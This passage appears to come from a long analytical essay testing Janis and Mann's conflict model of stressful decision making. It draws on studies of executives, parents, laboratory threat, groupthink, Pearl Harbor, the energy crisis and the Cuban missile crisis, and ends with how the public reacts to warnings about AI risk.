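Tait found that only the Mount St. Helens interviews had attempted to test the model before her own study. The main problem with those interviews was that everyone perceived about the same risk. The researchers also counted people as vigilant merely for seeking a lot of information, though a person can collect forecasts without considering where to go.

In a 1982 study by Weiss, which Tait also describes, managers analysed case studies of public policy. They reported more strain when a case contained more alternatives, but they didn't seek more or less information, and they justified their answers equally well. This is slight evidence against the idea that stress governs how people search for information. But the decisions were hypothetical, and Janis and Mann argued that such decisions are unlikely to produce the stress their model describes.

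Gendler and colleagues studied Israeli parents facing a real and frightening decision: whether to continue a pregnancy after a diagnosis. They expected parents to gather information carefully whatever they decided. Nearly all of those who chose to end the pregnancy reported a vigilant process, but three-quarters of those who continued scored 14 or less out of 21, which the researchers classed as poor. Of the parents who continued, 27% had decided on the day of the diagnosis.

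The researchers didn't measure stress, so we can't tell from the study whether the careful parents were moderately stressed and the others were panicking or calm. They also didn't ask the parents about the four questions. The parents who decided on the first day might have seen no serious risk in continuing, or lost hope of any good outcome, or never regarded termination as an option. Under the model, these parents would fall into different patterns, or some of them wouldn't have faced a decision at all, and we can't distinguish them by a low vigilance score.

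### Threat in the laboratory

Newer experiments can make a threat feel more real. In *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Laycock (2025) studied decisions with uncertain outcomes, where people have to learn from experience which choices work best. He argues that earlier findings conflict partly because experimenters frightened people with something unrelated to the task. He built a virtual world in which the threat was part of the decision.

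People under threat took longer to improve and still scored lower in the final rounds. A mathematical model of their choices suggested that they responded more to short-term rewards and were less likely to stick with an option. This resembles the couple by the river who load the car, unload it and then follow the neighbour, and it fits Janis and Mann's description of hypervigilance better than their description of avoidance.

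In another experiment, people had to keep learning while the rewards for their choices changed or varied at random. Models of this kind usually assume that a person updates an expectation like this:

new expectation = old expectation + a × (result − old expectation)

The learning rate, a, lies between 0 and 1. If someone expects 50 points from a choice and gets none, a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the expectation to 40, and a rate of 0.6 lowers it to 20. Laycock found that threat raised the learning rate and made people more consistent in choosing the option they currently thought best. He took this as evidence against "threat rigidity", the idea that people in danger fall back on fixed responses.

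Quick learning helps when conditions have changed, but when results vary by luck it makes people overreact to the latest one. The same reaction to threat could therefore improve some decisions and worsen others. Janis and Mann's curve can't account for this because it ties the quality of thinking to the amount of stress and not to the kind of problem. The experiment provides less evidence about avoidance, since Laycock varied the threat but not people's hope of finding a good solution. Participants were also paying close attention to the result of each choice, which avoiders try not to do.

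Laycock's studies of being judged are more directly relevant to avoidance. Among experienced and early-career military personnel and civilians, he found that people who worried about others' poor opinion of them were less motivated to deal with complexity. Training that felt like a test might make this worse, while training meant to help people learn could reduce the risk. In the experiments by McAllister, Mitchell and Beach, people who had to answer for their decisions chose more analytical methods. These findings could both be right if accountability makes people work harder on a problem they have to solve, while fear of criticism discourages them from taking on a difficult one. But Laycock measured people's willingness to engage with complexity, not how they searched or chose.

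### When the hasty method works

Janis and Mann expected vigilant people to make better decisions on the whole. In 1997 Johnston, Driskell and Salas reported that a hypervigilant procedure did well on a realistic task. Citing that study, Filipe and colleagues define hypervigilance as considering few alternatives, evaluating the available data quickly and hardly reviewing the options.

Gendler and colleagues describe theories of naturalistic decision making, which hold that people under pressure recognise a situation as similar to ones they have met before and do what usually works, rather than comparing lists of options. This can be a good method when there is little time and the situation keeps changing. An experienced firefighter would waste minutes by weighing up every way into a building. But Gendler and colleagues point out that parents who have just learned about a fetal heart defect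 have usually never faced anything like it, so they have no such experience to draw on.

The finding shows that a person can skip most of the options calmly, whereas Janis and Mann combine a quick search and a panicked state of mind in one pattern. The model may still be right that fear makes people search badly, as it seems to have done with Keinan's undergraduates, whose problems had correct answers and no time limit. But a short search isn't enough to conclude that a person panicked or decided badly. Researchers who score people only on how many of the seven criteria they meet will therefore underrate some good decisions.

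### Which comes first, the stress or the search?

The highly stressed executives in Tait's study considered fewer sites, which is the one result that resembles the predicted curve. Janis and Mann think that stress changes how people search, but Tait suggests that the effect may also run the other way. The executives may have been stressed because they had few workable sites to consider. A company that needs a deep-water port, a railway and cheap land may find only two suitable places in the country, which would give its president good reason to worry.

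Having many options can also change how people decide. Tait cites an experiment by Payne in which students chose between imaginary apartments. When there were only two, the students compared them in full. When there were more, they first eliminated some quickly and then compared the rest. Nobody had frightened them, and quick elimination was a reasonable way to handle a long list, but a researcher who saw only that step might have taken it for a sign of stress.

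Tait found that risk estimation rose with stress, but careful thinking could also have caused the stress. An executive who works out what a bad site would cost may frighten himself by doing so, while one who never does the calculation stays calm.

A researcher could test these explanations by measuring people's stress before they begin to search and again during the search. Surveys of finished decisions, including Tait's, can't do this. Laycock's evidence is stronger on this point because researchers can take these measurements in experiments that randomly assign people to a threat. His tasks, however, were less like a decision that could ruin a company.

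### Is the model testable?

In their book, Janis and Mann admitted that nobody had yet carried out a study "intended to be a 'crucial' experiment that would definitively test the model". They supported it mainly with research on emergencies, comparisons with rival theories and case histories that they interpreted after the fact. Even the experiment on bolstering before a choice tested a disagreement with Festinger, not whether hope, time and perceived risk lead to the model's five coping patterns.

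According to Tait, nobody had done such a test nine years later either, although other authors had cited the book more than 200 times. She suspected that the theory might be untestable. Experimenters can't ethically terrify people, and mild laboratory decisions can't test the model because it applies only to decisions that worry the person making them. Surveys are unreliable because defensive people distort their answers. That leaves case studies, where the researcher already knows the outcome. Even a perfect record of what people did would hardly distinguish the four defective patterns.

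The last of these difficulties is the easiest to overcome because the four questions are about beliefs, so a researcher doesn't have to infer the pattern from behaviour alone. She can ask people how dangerous they think each course is, whether they expect to find something better and how long they think they have, and check whether their answers predict what they do. The Yale experiment on hope and nuclear war took this approach, but it failed because the message didn't change anyone's hope, not because the idea was untestable.

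The ethical problem is also smaller than Tait suggests. Researchers don't have to create extreme stress, because they can study people in hospitals and on flood plains who are already under it. They can offer some of these people more time, or tell them about another option, and compare them with others who receive the usual care. Self-reports remain a weakness, since a woman who has persuaded herself that the roof is safe will report a low risk. Asking her before she has settled on a choice would help.

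The curve relating stress to the quality of thinking is harder to test, because a defender can explain any result. If people think better as stress rises, a defender can say that they had not yet reached the peak. If they think worse, they had passed it, and if nothing changes, the stress levels were on either side of it. To rule out these explanations, a researcher would need at least three levels of stress, a range wide enough to include real fear, and a decision made beforehand about which level counts as moderate. Tait had three levels, but she set them by dividing her executives into equal groups, so her moderate group was moderate only compared with the other executives.

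## Do governments in crises show the same patterns?

Janis and Mann thought that governments in crises show the same patterns. According to Tait, their book describes several public decisions as defensive avoidance, including Admiral Kimmel's failure at Pearl Harbor, the Nixon administration's neglect of warnings about an energy crisis, and San Francisco's ineffective planning for the desegregation of its schools.

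The model is harder to apply to a government than to a heart patient, because a researcher has to explain how one person's loss of hope becomes a group's behaviour, and has to infer from old documents what officials hoped and feared. The harm may also reach more people. A patient who avoids his surgeon mainly endangers himself, but George (1986) points out in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* that whatever keeps a leader calm may harm the people he is deciding for.

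### From one mind to a group

Janis's theory of groupthink links the conflict model to governments in crises. In *Group think*, he used the word for how members of a close-knit group think when their wish to agree overrides a realistic appraisal of their options. They become reluctant to judge their leaders' and colleagues' ideas harshly. Janis modelled the word on the vocabulary of Orwell's *1984* and wanted it to sound unpleasant.

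In the 1982 version of the theory, groupthink needs a cohesive group and is more likely when the group is badly organised, for example when it has cut itself off from outside opinion or has a leader who pushes his own preference. Janis thought that groupthink was also more likely when a group was under heavy stress from outside and had little hope of a better solution than the leader's. A recent failure, or a choice in which every feasible option seems wrong, could add to the danger by lowering the members' confidence.

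In a group, the leader's favourite takes the place of the individual's least objectionable option, and the members bolster it together.

Suppose the head teacher's letter about the concrete roof reaches a committee of the local council. The leader opens the meeting by saying that the hall should stay open until Christmas, because nobody has found anywhere else for six hundred pupils. One councillor says that surveyors always cover themselves. Another says that closing the hall would ruin the exams. An official has a second surveyor's letter in her bag, worse than the first, and decides not to mention it. Nobody objects, so each councillor concludes that the others must have good reasons for thinking the roof is safe.

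The councillors can feel more confident than the head teacher who put her letter in a drawer, since she knew it was there and they don't know that the second letter exists. Janis called people like the official "mindguards", because they protect the group from information that might disturb it.

Chapman (2006), in *Anxiety and defective decision making*, explains this behaviour in terms of emotion. She argues that a worrying decision creates an unspoken wish in the group to reduce its anxiety, and she matches the symptoms of groupthink to common psychological defences. Her paper is conceptual and has no data of its own.

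But the official with the letter knows that the roof may be dangerous and keeps quiet because she doesn't want to annoy the leader, so she isn't avoiding the threat. If every councillor were privately worried and kept quiet for the same reason, the committee would make the same decision without any defensive avoidance. News of an empty sports hall nearby might help a committee that had lost hope, but it would do less for one whose members were afraid to speak. Anyone who had only the minutes of the meeting would struggle to tell which committee was which.

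Researchers also disagree about what groupthink is. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, trace groupthink to Janis and Mann's model of individual decisions and find no consistent empirical support for groupthink. Aldag, who had earlier doubted that managers feel enough stress for the conflict model to apply to them, later wrote in The Psychologist that he and Fuller had counted at least four views of what the word means. Historians using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the same decision was groupthink.

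### Admiral Kimmel before Pearl Harbor

Husband Kimmel commanded the US Pacific Fleet, which President Roosevelt had moved to Hawaii in 1940. The Los Angeles Times, in *The U.S. military expected a Japanese attack in 1941* (2016), describes him as a strict, by-the-book officer who believed war with Japan was inevitable, so he was not complacent about Japan in general.

Kimmel had plenty of warnings. Officials in Washington were secretly reading Japan's diplomatic cables and knew when its embassies received orders to burn their code books. The heads of the Army and Navy repeatedly told commanders in the Pacific that an attack was coming, but never made the place or time clear. On 27 November 1941 they sent Kimmel a message they called a war warning. According to the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), the message told him that negotiations had stalled and that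 Japan might act at any moment, and ordered him to carry out a "defensive deployment".

Kimmel could have sent patrol planes to search the ocean all round Oahu, kept more of his ships at sea, or put the base on a higher alert. Each option had drawbacks, because he also had orders to prepare an attack of his own, and a full search would have tied up planes and crews. He didn't order that search, and on 7 December Japanese aircraft bombed the fleet in harbour.

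If Kimmel was a defensive avoider, he saw that he couldn't both prepare his attack and protect the base, gave up on finding a way to do both, and persuaded himself that Japan would strike somewhere else. We would expect him to have brushed aside news that pointed to Hawaii or exaggerated how ready he was.

The message itself gives a simpler explanation. An article in American Heritage that defends Kimmel quotes it as predicting a Japanese move against the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula in south-east Asia, or possibly Borneo. Kimmel was to deploy defensively in preparation for a war plan that began with a raid on the Marshall Islands. At about the same time, Washington ordered half the Army's fighters in Hawaii to outlying islands. Officers in Washington would hardly have done this if they had thought Pearl Harbor was a likely target.

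Kimmel may therefore have taken the threat seriously and looked for it where his superiors told him to look. In the model's terms, he would have answered "no" when asked whether it was dangerous to leave Oahu as it was. That is closer to unconflicted adherence than to defensive avoidance, and he may have had better reasons for that answer than the couple who trusted their garden wall.

Another article in American Heritage says that the defenders largely ignored their information and that their preparations were utterly inadequate. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why. The charge that would come closest to showing avoidance is that Kimmel knew of advice about where and how far to search and ignored it. Gannon (1994), in *Reopen the Kimmel Case*, says that this charge is false. The head of the Navy had counted the missing search heavily against Kimmel in 1944, when he reviewed a naval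 court's findings. If Gannon is correct, the failure to search was a mistake or a gamble, and little evidence remains that Kimmel was turning away from bad news.

Janis also used Pearl Harbor as an example of groupthink. Officers in Hawaii may have reassured one another, but they had also read the same warnings. People with the same misleading evidence often make the same mistake without any pressure to agree.

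### The Nixon administration and the energy warnings

The warnings about energy came more slowly. American oil production peaked in 1970, demand kept growing, and imports filled the gap. Officials and oil experts warned that the country was becoming dependent on producers who could cut off its supply. In October 1973, after war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers reduced their output and stopped selling oil to the United States, and drivers queued for petrol.

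Before the embargo, the administration could have let fuel prices rise so that people used less, paid for large reserve stocks, rationed fuel, or tried to improve relations with the Arab states by supporting Israel somewhat less. None of these options was attractive. Janis and Mann's reading is plausible on its face, because a president who expects to dislike every option has a motive to put the subject off and to believe whoever tells him the danger is distant.

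But Nixon could have understood the danger and still put the subject off. He had imposed price controls in 1971, and removing them from fuel would have annoyed voters immediately to prevent a shortage that might never come. A politician can make that calculation calmly and without distorting any information, though it may be selfish or short-sighted. George adds that rivalry between departments can also make policymaking work badly, regardless of the president's feelings.

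The administration also gave energy some attention. Nixon sent Congress messages about it in 1971 and April 1973, and in the later one he ended the quotas that had limited oil imports. A president might take small steps like these to feel that he was dealing with the problem, which would be avoidance, or because he could get nothing larger through Congress. Private papers from before the embargo could help show which explanation is right. A memo that weighed the risk of a shortage against the votes he might lose would count against avoidance, whereas an instruction to stop sending him bad news about oil would count for it.

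Because Janis and Mann interpreted these cases after the fact, systematic scoring of crises is a better test.

### Israel's crises of 1967 and 1973

Brecher (1979), in *State Behavior in International Crisis*, built a model of how governments cope with stress and applied it to Israel's crises of 1967 and 1973. According to Tait, Brecher based the model on Janis and Mann and tested it by having two people code descriptions of the crises. Their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Brecher concluded that the Israeli leaders considered their alternatives more carefully as stress rose to a moderate level, and less carefully once it became intense.

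Tait's executives showed little sign of this curve, perhaps because choosing a factory site never frightened them enough. Israel's ministers faced wars they feared the country might not survive, so they are much more likely to have reached the high-stress end of the curve.

Brecher also assessed 23 hypotheses that came from studies of the crisis of 1914, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. More than two-thirds, or at least 16, held up. If each had an even chance of holding up by luck, independently of the others, 16 or more would do so about one time in twenty. The hypotheses surely overlapped, so this figure overstates the evidence for them. Still, it is much better to test hypotheses on crises other than the ones that suggested them.

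However, two crises in one country can't establish a general curve. Time also tends to run out as a crisis approaches war, so the leaders may have considered fewer alternatives at the end because they had less time, regardless of stress. George warns that the point at which stress begins to do harm varies between people and tasks, and even from day to day for one person doing the same task. The make-up of a group also changes the curve. For these reasons, he considers the curve of limited practical use.

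*The Fallacy of Democratic Victory*, a study of four Arab-Israeli wars including those of 1967 and 1973, also concludes that the quality of decisions depended on how serious a threat the state faced, as well as on how united its leaders were. Janis would agree that unity matters, though he saw close-knit groups as the setting in which groupthink develops.

A leader's way of coping can also change within days. George's example is Harry Truman, who first responded to news that China had entered the Korean War by blaming his Republican opponents, then settled down and dealt with it. Truman would have been classified as passing the blame if scored on his first reaction, but perhaps as vigilant if scored later. George thinks a brief defensive reaction can help by giving a badly shaken person time to recover before looking for information. But a sudden crisis may not leave that time. George also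 reports political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's suggestion that events during a crisis can threaten a leader's self-esteem and expose weaknesses he had kept under control.

### Did better procedures bring better outcomes?

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) carried out the best-known test of whether careful deliberation leads to better outcomes. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, they examined how American presidents made decisions in 19 crises after the Second World War. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision making, taken from Janis and Mann's criteria for vigilance, such as surveying too few options or failing to plan for setbacks. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected US vital interests and the level of international conflict.

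Crises in which the president's decision making showed many symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase conflict. Using outside experts improved on Janis's earlier method, in which he himself judged both how well a group had deliberated and how badly things had turned out.

With only 19 cases, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to pass the usual 5% significance test. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.06 and 0.78. A study of this size can suggest that careful procedures go with better outcomes, but it can't show how much they help.

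Some crises are also harder than others. If an ally's government is already collapsing when the president hears about it, he has few options to survey, and the crisis will probably end badly whatever he does. Such cases would link poor procedures to poor outcomes even if the procedures made no difference. Good outcomes can have outside causes too. George mainly credits shared fear of nuclear war for the fact that no confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union led to fighting between their forces. A president's decisions might therefore look better than they were because the Soviet leader was also afraid of war.

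Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, repeated the analysis with 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and 21 foreign policy experts. They too found that better handling of information went with better outcomes, both for national interests and for the level of conflict, as did better group organisation. Because the link also appeared in this later set of cases, it is unlikely to be an accident of the original 19.

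They also found that features of the situation made very little difference to the outcome or to how well the group handled information. This finding is worse for the conflict model, because Janis's theory includes stress and low hope among those features. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), an earlier study that built on the 19 crises, identified five conditions behind the errors, and neither stress nor lost hope was among them. The five were no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, an inflated view of the group, closed minds, and pressure to agree.

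Groups may therefore deliberate badly mostly because of how their leaders run them. But it would help to know first how much the crises differed in stress. If nearly all of them were very stressful, stress couldn't explain why some groups did better than others. The Mount St. Helens interviews had the same problem. It is also easier to tell from case histories whether a president let his advisers disagree than whether he had lost hope.

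Careful procedures don't guarantee a good result. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, cite earlier critics who noted that two American operations ended badly after deliberations that looked vigilant. These were the response to Cambodia's seizure of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran in 1980. Janis and Mann claim only that vigilance improves the odds, so two failures don't refute them. Choi and Kim's own study of 30 teams in organisations facing impending crises is more of a problem, because symptoms of defective decision making didn't predict how well the teams performed. One of the two clusters of groupthink symptoms they found was associated with better performance.

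### The dispute over the missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and a group of advisers known as ExCom debated what to do, and Janis thought highly of how they worked. The crisis was one of the 19 that Janis, Herek and Huth scored.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, used the Cuban missile crisis to check Herek, Janis and Huth's (1987) study because it was the best understood and most thoroughly documented of their 19 cases. He argued that they had relied on sources that new evidence had shown to be incomplete, and he questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for judging decisions. His objection also casts doubt on their findings about the other 18 crises, because the researchers had even less reason to trust those records.

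Herek and his colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). Changing the score of one crisis out of 19 probably would not reverse the overall trend. It matters more whether gaps in the sources affect all the crises alike. Random gaps would weaken the measured link between procedures and outcomes, so the true link would probably be stronger than the one the researchers found. But if officials described their deliberations more generously after a success than after a failure, the researchers could have found a link that never existed.

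Historians have continued to revise accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Dobbs says in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* that many accounts are incomplete or inaccurate and focus too much on the rational actors at the centre. *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, published by the Arms Control Association, describes how the American and Soviet governments went on arguing for weeks, mostly out of public view, about Soviet bombers in Cuba and about inspecting the removal of the missiles.

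The score also depends on where the researcher begins the assessment. An essay on the crisis in The New York Review of Books quotes Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy, who recalled that in September nobody had thought it necessary to plan for what they would do if the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, disregarded their warnings. Bundy called this "a failure of foresight". Kennedy's group started almost from nothing on 16 October and reached its basic decision, a naval quarantine of Cuba, on the 20th. By Janis and Mann's standards, the advisers planned badly in September, but a researcher who began with the discovery of the missiles would miss this.

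*The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a paper presented in January 2026, also disputes Janis's view of the October discussions, arguing that faulty premises guided ExCom throughout. A group can compare six options conscientiously and still be wrong about what its opponent wants. Whether that error counts as a lapse in vigilance depends on whether anyone had evidence against the premise and whether the group listened.

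*Rationality at the Brink* (1978) gives a cognitive explanation for such errors, which doesn't require leaders to have lost hope of finding a good solution. Leaders in a crisis want to avoid both a humiliating retreat and a war, and these aims conflict. When the situation is ambiguous, the article argues, a leader will tend to suppress the conflict by seeing the problem in a way that makes one policy appear to serve both aims. He may come to think that standing firm is also the safest course. This would look exactly like bolstering from outside, but on this account even a leader who expected to find a good solution would do it. To tell the two explanations apart, a historian would have to find out whether leaders did it more after they had given up looking for something better.

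### Knowing how it ended

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it is a serious problem for anyone who scores historical decisions, because the scorer usually knows how they turned out.

A scorer who knows how a crisis ended can find a link between poor decision making and bad outcomes where none exists. Suppose that ten crises ended well and ten ended badly, and that the presidents showed three symptoms of poor decision making in every one. The records are patchy, so the scorer can't always tell whether a president looked at enough options. If she gives presidents the benefit of the doubt in the successes and counts two symptoms, but resolves doubts against them in the failures and counts four, her scores will correlate perfectly with the outcomes.

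A second scorer who knew the same endings might make the same adjustments and so agree almost completely with the first. Brecher's figure of 0.85 shows that his coders read the descriptions in a similar way, but not that the descriptions or the coders were free of hindsight. Herek and his colleagues solved part of the problem by having outside experts rate the outcomes, so nobody's opinion of the deliberations could directly affect those ratings. Knowing the outcome could still affect how people rated the deliberations, because anyone reading about how Kennedy's advisers discussed the missiles knows that there was no war.

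Schafer and Crichlow wrote detailed definitions of what they were looking for and applied them to each case, which leaves a scorer less room to give or withhold the benefit of the doubt. The definitions can't remove hindsight from the books the scorer reads, whose authors also knew what had happened. Everybody who read the cables after 7 December 1941 knew which ones mattered, but Kimmel had to read them before the attack, alongside a warning that named the Philippines and Borneo as possible targets.

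Hindsight can affect the theory as well as the scoring. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that Janis derived the symptoms of groupthink by contrasting fiascos with two successes. Those cases were bound to fit the symptoms, so they can't also count as evidence for them. Only cases he hadn't used can provide that evidence, and the missile crisis, which he had admired for years, was a poor choice for a fresh test.

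A better study would give scorers only documents that officials wrote before the outcome, with the names disguised. That would be nearly impossible with the Cuban missile crisis, but it could work with crises that most people have forgotten. To test the conflict model, the scorers would also have to record whether the leaders still expected to find a better solution, and then check whether leaders who had lost that expectation stopped asking for information.

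## When do individuals avoid thinking about AI risk?

Some researchers think that advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Suppose a bus driver hears one of these researchers say so on the radio and changes the station. This would be defensive avoidance if he believes her, dreads all his options and has given up on finding a better one. But he may think she is wrong, or he may agree with her and see nothing he could do about it.

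No published study seems to have applied the conflict model or the Melbourne questionnaire to AI risk. Here, AI risk means the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Researchers have asked people how worried they are and which warnings would make them act. The answers are relevant to the model's four questions, but any conclusions about coping patterns are inferences.

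### Do people think the danger is real?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, though this doesn't mean they expect a catastrophe. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked them every year since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In June 2026 only 9% felt more excited than concerned. British adults answered similarly in *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774, in which 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited.

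Neither question mentions loss of control. People who work on AI safety have been circulating a claim that the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public interest in AI, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, just as the warnings were getting louder. The claim sounds like evidence of mass avoidance.

The evidence for this is poor. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the US and Europe, and the Foundation's announcement of the results doesn't mention any such fall. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the Foundation, used the same survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and wrote that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60% in various polls.

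The way someone counts the answers could produce a gap of that size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that in the summer of 2025, 31% of 1,509 Americans were extremely concerned about this, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The share of Americans who are worried is 31%, 58% or 85%, depending on which answers the pollster includes. If someone compared "very or extremely" in one survey with "extremely" in another, concern would seem to have nearly halved even if the answers were the same.

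People can also believe in a danger without worrying much about it. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* discusses a 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. But 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, 21% worried a fair amount and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Wilson thinks at least 22% should have been worrying a lot.

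The gap between belief and worry is real but smaller than it looks. Even if everyone who worried a lot was a believer, at least 12 of the 22 percentage points of believers didn't worry a lot. But all of the believers could be among the 28% who worried at least a fair amount, so the poll doesn't show that anyone expected extinction and felt calm about it. People who ticked "moderately likely" for something up to 50 years away may also not have firmly believed it.

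Many people also seem to think that the harm will fall on somebody else. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. Someone who sees a serious risk to society, but perhaps not to themselves, has little reason to feel the stress that Janis and Mann think drives people either to search for information or to avoid the issue.

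### Does acting seem costly?

The man with the narrowed artery risked death whatever he chose. Few members of the public face a choice like that over AI, because campaigners usually ask them only to sign a petition or write to a politician.

The possible cost of regulation didn't put off the British respondents. They were asked to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies. On the four where opinion was clearest, three to seven times as many people chose regulation as opposed it. They gave up nothing by answering, and some might change their minds if the rules cost them money. Still, the model predicts defensive avoidance only for people in severe conflict, and somebody who wants stronger rules and sees little against them isn't in conflict. If he never writes to his representative, the most likely reason is that most people do little about any political issue, which is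 how Fiske explained inaction over nuclear war.

People whose work depends on AI have more reason to feel torn. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" described by Trippenbach and colleagues use AI a great deal and trust it more than most people do, but they are also twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. Wanting and fearing the same thing is decisional conflict, yet these people don't avoid the subject. They follow the news closely and join protests more often than their neighbours. However, the researchers singled them out partly because they were willing to take civic action, so we can't tell from them how such a conflict affects most people.

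### Does any better course seem available?

Among the British respondents, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, yet 85% wanted it to pass stronger laws. Those who favoured regulation were more likely to vote and to be politically active than those who didn't. This may suggest that losing hope in the government didn't make most people drop the subject. In one focus group, a policy researcher said that giving up on rules because you had given up on government "would be surrender".

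This is only weak evidence against Janis and Mann's model. People who distrust one government may expect the next to do better, so they still have hope in the model's sense. People who had lost hope about the subject were also probably less willing to join a focus group on it.

The same project tested five policy messages, which people rated from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive ones named who was responsible, what could go wrong and what should be done. Messages that offered a hopeful vision without a plan did well while people were listening but badly after they had thought about them. Janis and Mann would expect this, because such a message gives people no reason to think a better solution exists. But the messages differed in several ways at once, and the researchers measured how persuasive people found them, not whether anyone stopped paying attention.

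A person may also have found a better course that pollsters don't count. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A bookkeeper who spends her evenings learning another trade has acted on the warning, although she would look passive to a researcher who recorded only petitions and protests. Retraining wouldn't protect her from a system that nobody could control, but she may not believe in that danger.

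### Does time seem short?

Sixty-five percent of the British respondents thought AI was developing too fast, but they didn't necessarily think they were running out of time to do something about it. They expected some harms soon, such as the loss of privacy. Biological weapons and threats to the control of nuclear weapons frightened them but seemed less likely.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people may avoid thinking about AI risk because they tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. If some ability of AI systems doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times as great after ten years, but someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year will predict that it will be only 11 times as great. That person would think there was plenty of time, and waiting might be reasonable if the forecast were correct.

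Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares says he believes there is too little time for campaigners to spend years gradually introducing the public to the subject. He notes that the heads of AI companies have spoken of AI outperforming human AI researchers within one to four years.

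Persuading people of such a deadline could change how they cope. Janis and Mann would predict hypervigilance in people who expect a solution but see no time to reach it. The surveys show little panic over AI, and the simplest explanation is that few people accept both the danger and the deadline.

### Do people turn away from reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, which people defend against by clinging to their self-esteem and existing worldview. On this account, someone told that AI may kill everyone will notice the message because it is stark, then minimise or reject it.

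Janis and Mann would attribute avoidance to lost hope. But if terror management theory is right, mentioning death would be enough to cause some resistance, even to a warning that came with a good remedy.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, and tested them on 1,063 American adults over two days in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. On average, each person saw every message a little over three times.

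A simple way to score a message in such a test is

score = (times picked as most motivating − times picked as least motivating) / times shown

If 1,000 people saw a message, 300 picked it as most motivating and 200 as least, it would score 0.1.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well and were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second-worst in most groups, though they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

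The method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the numerators of the 18 messages' scores add up to zero. Unless all the messages tied, some would have scored below zero even if every one of them could get everybody to visit their representative's office. The existential messages may have moved people a little or a lot, or put them off.

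The other results also fit badly with the idea that people recoil from death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which kill people in large numbers, did moderately well. In focus groups on the children theme, people kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Online searches about AI and suicide also surged in August 2025 after news of one of those deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. A defender of terror management theory could reply that a stranger's death is easier to think about than one's own. That would explain the interest in suicides, but would less easily explain why the weapons messages did moderately well.

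Trippenbach and colleagues offer two further explanations, that people struggle to grasp exponential growth and that nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. Both are reasons to think the danger is small or far away, which would make people complacent, not avoidant. The researchers also cite surveys in which both the public and experts consider a catastrophe unlikely. People who think that have no need to defend themselves against the message, and we would expect them to rank it last. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that people avoid AI warnings because the warnings mention death.

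They also had to explain why *The Day After* affected its audience. They say it changed public opinion because viewers remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. But Fiske's review found no such change in people's views on arms control.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested AI warnings with a more demanding design. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between how many people are concerned about AI and how few take part in campaigns. In the trial that followed, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index of the results, environmental damage scored 100 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest of the harms tested. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition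 for AI regulation.

This is better evidence than a ranking because it includes something people did. But as a test of avoidance it has the same gap, since the researchers weren't trying to find out whether people believed the warning, expected a solution or would have refused to read more. A resident can object to a data centre at a planning meeting next month, but there is no obvious place for her to object to extinction. She may know that she has no way to affect the larger danger.

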